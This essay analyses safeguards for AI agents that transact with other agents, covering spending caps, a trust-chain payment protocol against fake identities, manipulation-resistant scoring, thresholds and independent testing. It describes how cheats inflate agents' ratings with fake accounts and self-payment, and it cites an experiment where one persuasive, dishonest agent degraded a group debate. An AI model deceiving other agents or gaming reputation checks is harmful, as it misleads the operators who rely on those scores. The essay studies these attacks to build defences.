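A cap on what each agent can spend with any one supplier limits the loss even when the supplier's score is wrong. If 1,000 agents trust the same wrong score and each pays a dishonest supplier $15,000, they lose $15 million. With a $500 cap, they lose at most $500,000. The cap doesn't make a wrong score less likely, but it keeps the loss small enough for an insurer to hold the money to cover it.

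The Gradient Institute wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) for the Australian government's industry department, which published it in August. The report advises organisations to set a policy on which unfamiliar agents their own agents may deal with, at what stakes and after what checks. It also recommends hard limits on how quickly an agent can act and how much it can spend. Where companies share a marketplace, it suggests a clearance period during which a person can still stop a transaction.

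In one of its examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the cap while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its cap only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. To avoid this, an agent has to check its cap when it commits the money. Reid and colleagues draw on existing research and do not test the controls, and they acknowledge that choosing the right limits is difficult.

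A limit for each supplier also fails if one cheat controls many suppliers. With 100 identities, a cheat could take $50,000 from an agent that limits each supplier to $500. *AgentValve*, published in October 2026, proposes a payment protocol that limits the total amount at risk from all of a cheat's identities together.

1. A few accounts that everyone assumes to be honest extend fixed amounts of trust, measured in money, to other agents. A new provider can obtain a starting amount by paying a non-refundable fee of the same size.
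2. When a client wants to pay a provider, software looks for chains of trust leading from one to the other. The unused trust along those chains must cover the whole payment.
3. A smart contract checks the chains, makes the payment and reserves the same amount of trust on every link it used. No other payment can use the reserved trust.
4. The client reports how the job went. After a good report, the contract releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link from the client to the provider, worth the amount paid. After a neutral report, it only releases the trust. After a bad one, it cancels the trust permanently.
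5. If the client sends no report by a deadline, anyone can ask the contract to treat the job as neutral.

Suppose honest agents have only two links to a cheat's accounts, each worth $10. Every chain from an honest client to the cheat must cross one of those links, so honest agents can have at most $20 at risk at any moment. The cheat can create thousands of accounts and have them vouch for one another for millions of dollars, but the limit stays at $20.

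In simulations with up to 10,000 fake accounts, the money at risk stayed within the limit. Under two simpler policies, which added up good reviews or the value of past business, the money at risk grew in proportion to the number of accounts. A proof establishes the limit, so the simulations mainly confirm that the prototype works as intended.

The more informative test measured how many honest payments the protocol refuses. The researchers built a trust network from real Ethereum payments, with 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links, and tried 100 payments of about $12 or less. For 44 of them, the network did not contain enough trust to support the payment by any route. The protocol accepted 13 of the 100 under its tightest limits on the length and number of chains, and 50 under the loosest. On larger and denser artificial networks, it accepted 98% to 100% of payments when it could combine at least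 two chains of up to ten links. Processing a payment over a single direct link cost 4 to 21 cents.

Today's sparse network would therefore block half of honest small payments, and the $15,000 contract review would be far too large to go through. The protocol also limits only the money at risk at one time, so total losses can be higher. If clients don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the contract releases the trust and the cheat can take another $20. A provider can also earn more trust through honest work and then steal up to the new limit.

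Dishonest clients can also do damage by paying honest providers through other agents' links and then filing bad reports, which cancels trust that honest clients need. They can also repeatedly reserve trust and let the deadline pass. The protocol covers only payments, so a limit on a malicious skill's price does not contain the damage if the skill leaks an operator's passwords.

### Scores that are harder to move

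A rater can make its score harder to manipulate by changing how it combines reviews. Taking the median, or middle value, stops a single absurd rating from ruining a score, which can happen in the ERC-8004 registries if a service uses a plain average. But the median offers little protection against many fake ratings with plausible values. Suppose an agent has ten honest ratings of 80. A cheat needs 30 fake ratings of 100 to raise the average to 95, but only 11 to raise the median to 100.

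The median is also a poor summary of reviews that record only success or failure. The candidate for the contract review succeeded in 75% of the reviews that seemed independent, so its median is a success. An agent could steal from two in every five clients and still have a perfect median. An average of ratings between 0 and 100 suits such records better because every failure lowers it.

Counting each reviewer only once per agent stops a single account from flooding an agent's record, but it doesn't stop someone from opening more accounts. On Base, one operator's 80 accounts each gave top marks to ten agents, and a limit of one review per agent might not have removed any of those reviews. The limit works only if new identities are hard to obtain. Reid and colleagues suggest linking agents to the people behind them and allowing each person one basic credential, though they note that such checks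 are hard to scale. They also cite researchers who traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 human owners.

A rater could instead count only reviews from clients who have paid the agent. This would have excluded most reviewers on Base, where few had made a payment of the usual kind. But a cheat can pay its own agent and get the money back, so it could reuse the same $100 for each of the 160 fake successes that the candidate needs and pay little more than transaction fees. If the marketplace kept 5% of every payment, the same fakes would cost $800. That might deter someone who wants a $20 job, but it's too little to deter someone who stands to gain $15,000.

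Proof that a rater calculated its score correctly doesn't show that the score is accurate. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) that cryptographic tools can show that a program ran as claimed, or that data came from a particular source, but not that the data is true. For example, a rater could prove that it averaged a set of reviews correctly, but the score would still be misleading if the reviews were fake.

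These methods also depend on clients recognising bad work. If a contract review misses a flaw that a thief exploits a year later, the client may already have paid and honestly given it top marks.

### Graded responses and separate thresholds

A graded rule makes the change at a threshold less abrupt, and it also changes who gains from cheating. In the earlier example, passing a gate at 70 was worth $1,000 to a tool maker and each faked point cost $100, so a maker at 69 gained by faking one point. If a graded rule instead spreads the $1,000 evenly over scores from 50 to 100, each point is worth $20, and no maker gains by faking points.

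But if faking a point costs less than $20, every maker gains by faking points up to 100, while a gate gives them no reason to go past 70. Graded rules therefore work best with scores that are expensive to fake. They also keep sending some money to a candidate that deserves none, so a finding of theft or malware should stop all business with that candidate at once.

An operator who needs a yes-or-no decision can use one threshold for adopting a tool and a lower one for dropping it. In the earlier example, the tool's true quality was 71 and its readings varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about 43% of updates moved it across a single threshold of 70. If agents instead adopt a tool at 75 and drop it below 65, this tool, once in use, has a 0.13% chance of being dropped at each update.

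Using separate thresholds for adopting and dropping tools means that identical tools get different treatment. A new tool of the same quality as one already in use reaches the adoption threshold of 75 in only about 2% of readings, so adoption would take 44 updates on average. An established tool whose quality has declined to 69 would also stay in use for about 44 updates on average. If all agents choose 65 as their lower threshold, a tool that falls below it still loses all its customers at once.

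### When the score is missing

Most agents in the ERC-8004 registries have no client feedback, so operators have to decide in advance what to do when there is no score. The easiest mistake is to treat a missing warning as a pass. When Koc and colleagues calculated the overlap between scanners, they counted skills with missing, failed or out-of-date scans as unflagged, which makes sense for that purpose. An installer that did the same would let through all 1,813 skills for which VirusTotal had no current result, and an attacker would gain by making a scan fail.

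Treating a missing score as a failure is safer for each agent, but it lets one rater's outage stop every agent that relies on it, much as Cloudflare's default score of zero made customers' rules block real visitors. Xiong and Zhang recommend keeping "unknown" as a separate result and sending those cases to their own review queue. The right response also depends on why the score is missing. The defaults in the table are suggestions drawn from these cases, and nobody appears to have tested them on agents.

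| Why there is no score | Possible default | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has rated the candidate | Allow small, reversible jobs, and check the candidate before larger ones | Cheats can return under new names for small jobs |
| The rater is down or returns nonsense | Use the last good score for a day, then pass larger jobs to a person | The candidate may have turned malicious since |
| The rater has withdrawn the score | Stop until someone finds out why | An honest candidate loses business in the meantime |

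### The agent's own checks

An agent that tests a candidate itself can notice problems that every rater missed, but the test is less useful if it repeats the rater's work. Suppose a rater and an agent's own test each miss 10% of bad candidates. If their errors are independent, the test catches 90% of the bad candidates that the rater missed. If the errors have a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's panel, it catches only 55%. If a highly rated candidate for the $15,000 job has a 2% chance of being bad, the test saves an average of $270 with independent errors and $165 with correlated ones.

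Asking more copies of the same model helps little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on one model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters, and together they did no better than one agent. Discussion can make matters worse, as in an experiment cited by Reid and colleagues in which one persuasive, dishonest agent lowered the accuracy of a group debate by 10 to 40 percentage points.

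A check that observes what a candidate does is less likely to repeat a rater's mistakes than one that reads the same description the rater read. Koc and colleagues say the most accurate way to check a skill is to run it in an isolated environment and watch which tools it calls and where it sends data, but that this is too expensive to do easily for a whole hub. A skill might also behave well during the test and misbehave later. For a contract review, an agent could plant a few known bugs and see whether the candidate finds them, though this tests the candidate's ability and not its honesty.

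Agents could reduce the cost of checking by testing a random sample of the tools they are about to install. Suppose 1,000 agents each test 1% of their tools at $20 a test, and each test has an independent 50% chance of exposing a bad tool. Each agent spends an average of 20 cents per tool, and if all 1,000 are about to install the same bad tool, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is about 99%. The chance is lower if all the agents run the same test, because a bad tool that passes it once may pass every time.

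The other agents benefit only if the one that finds the fault reports it where they will see it, and if a dishonest rival can't post false reports there. Each operator also has a reason to leave the testing to others, since skipping it saves 20 cents a tool and hardly lowers the chance that someone will find the fault. Random checks are therefore more likely if a framework's developers turn them on by default, as they already do with thresholds.
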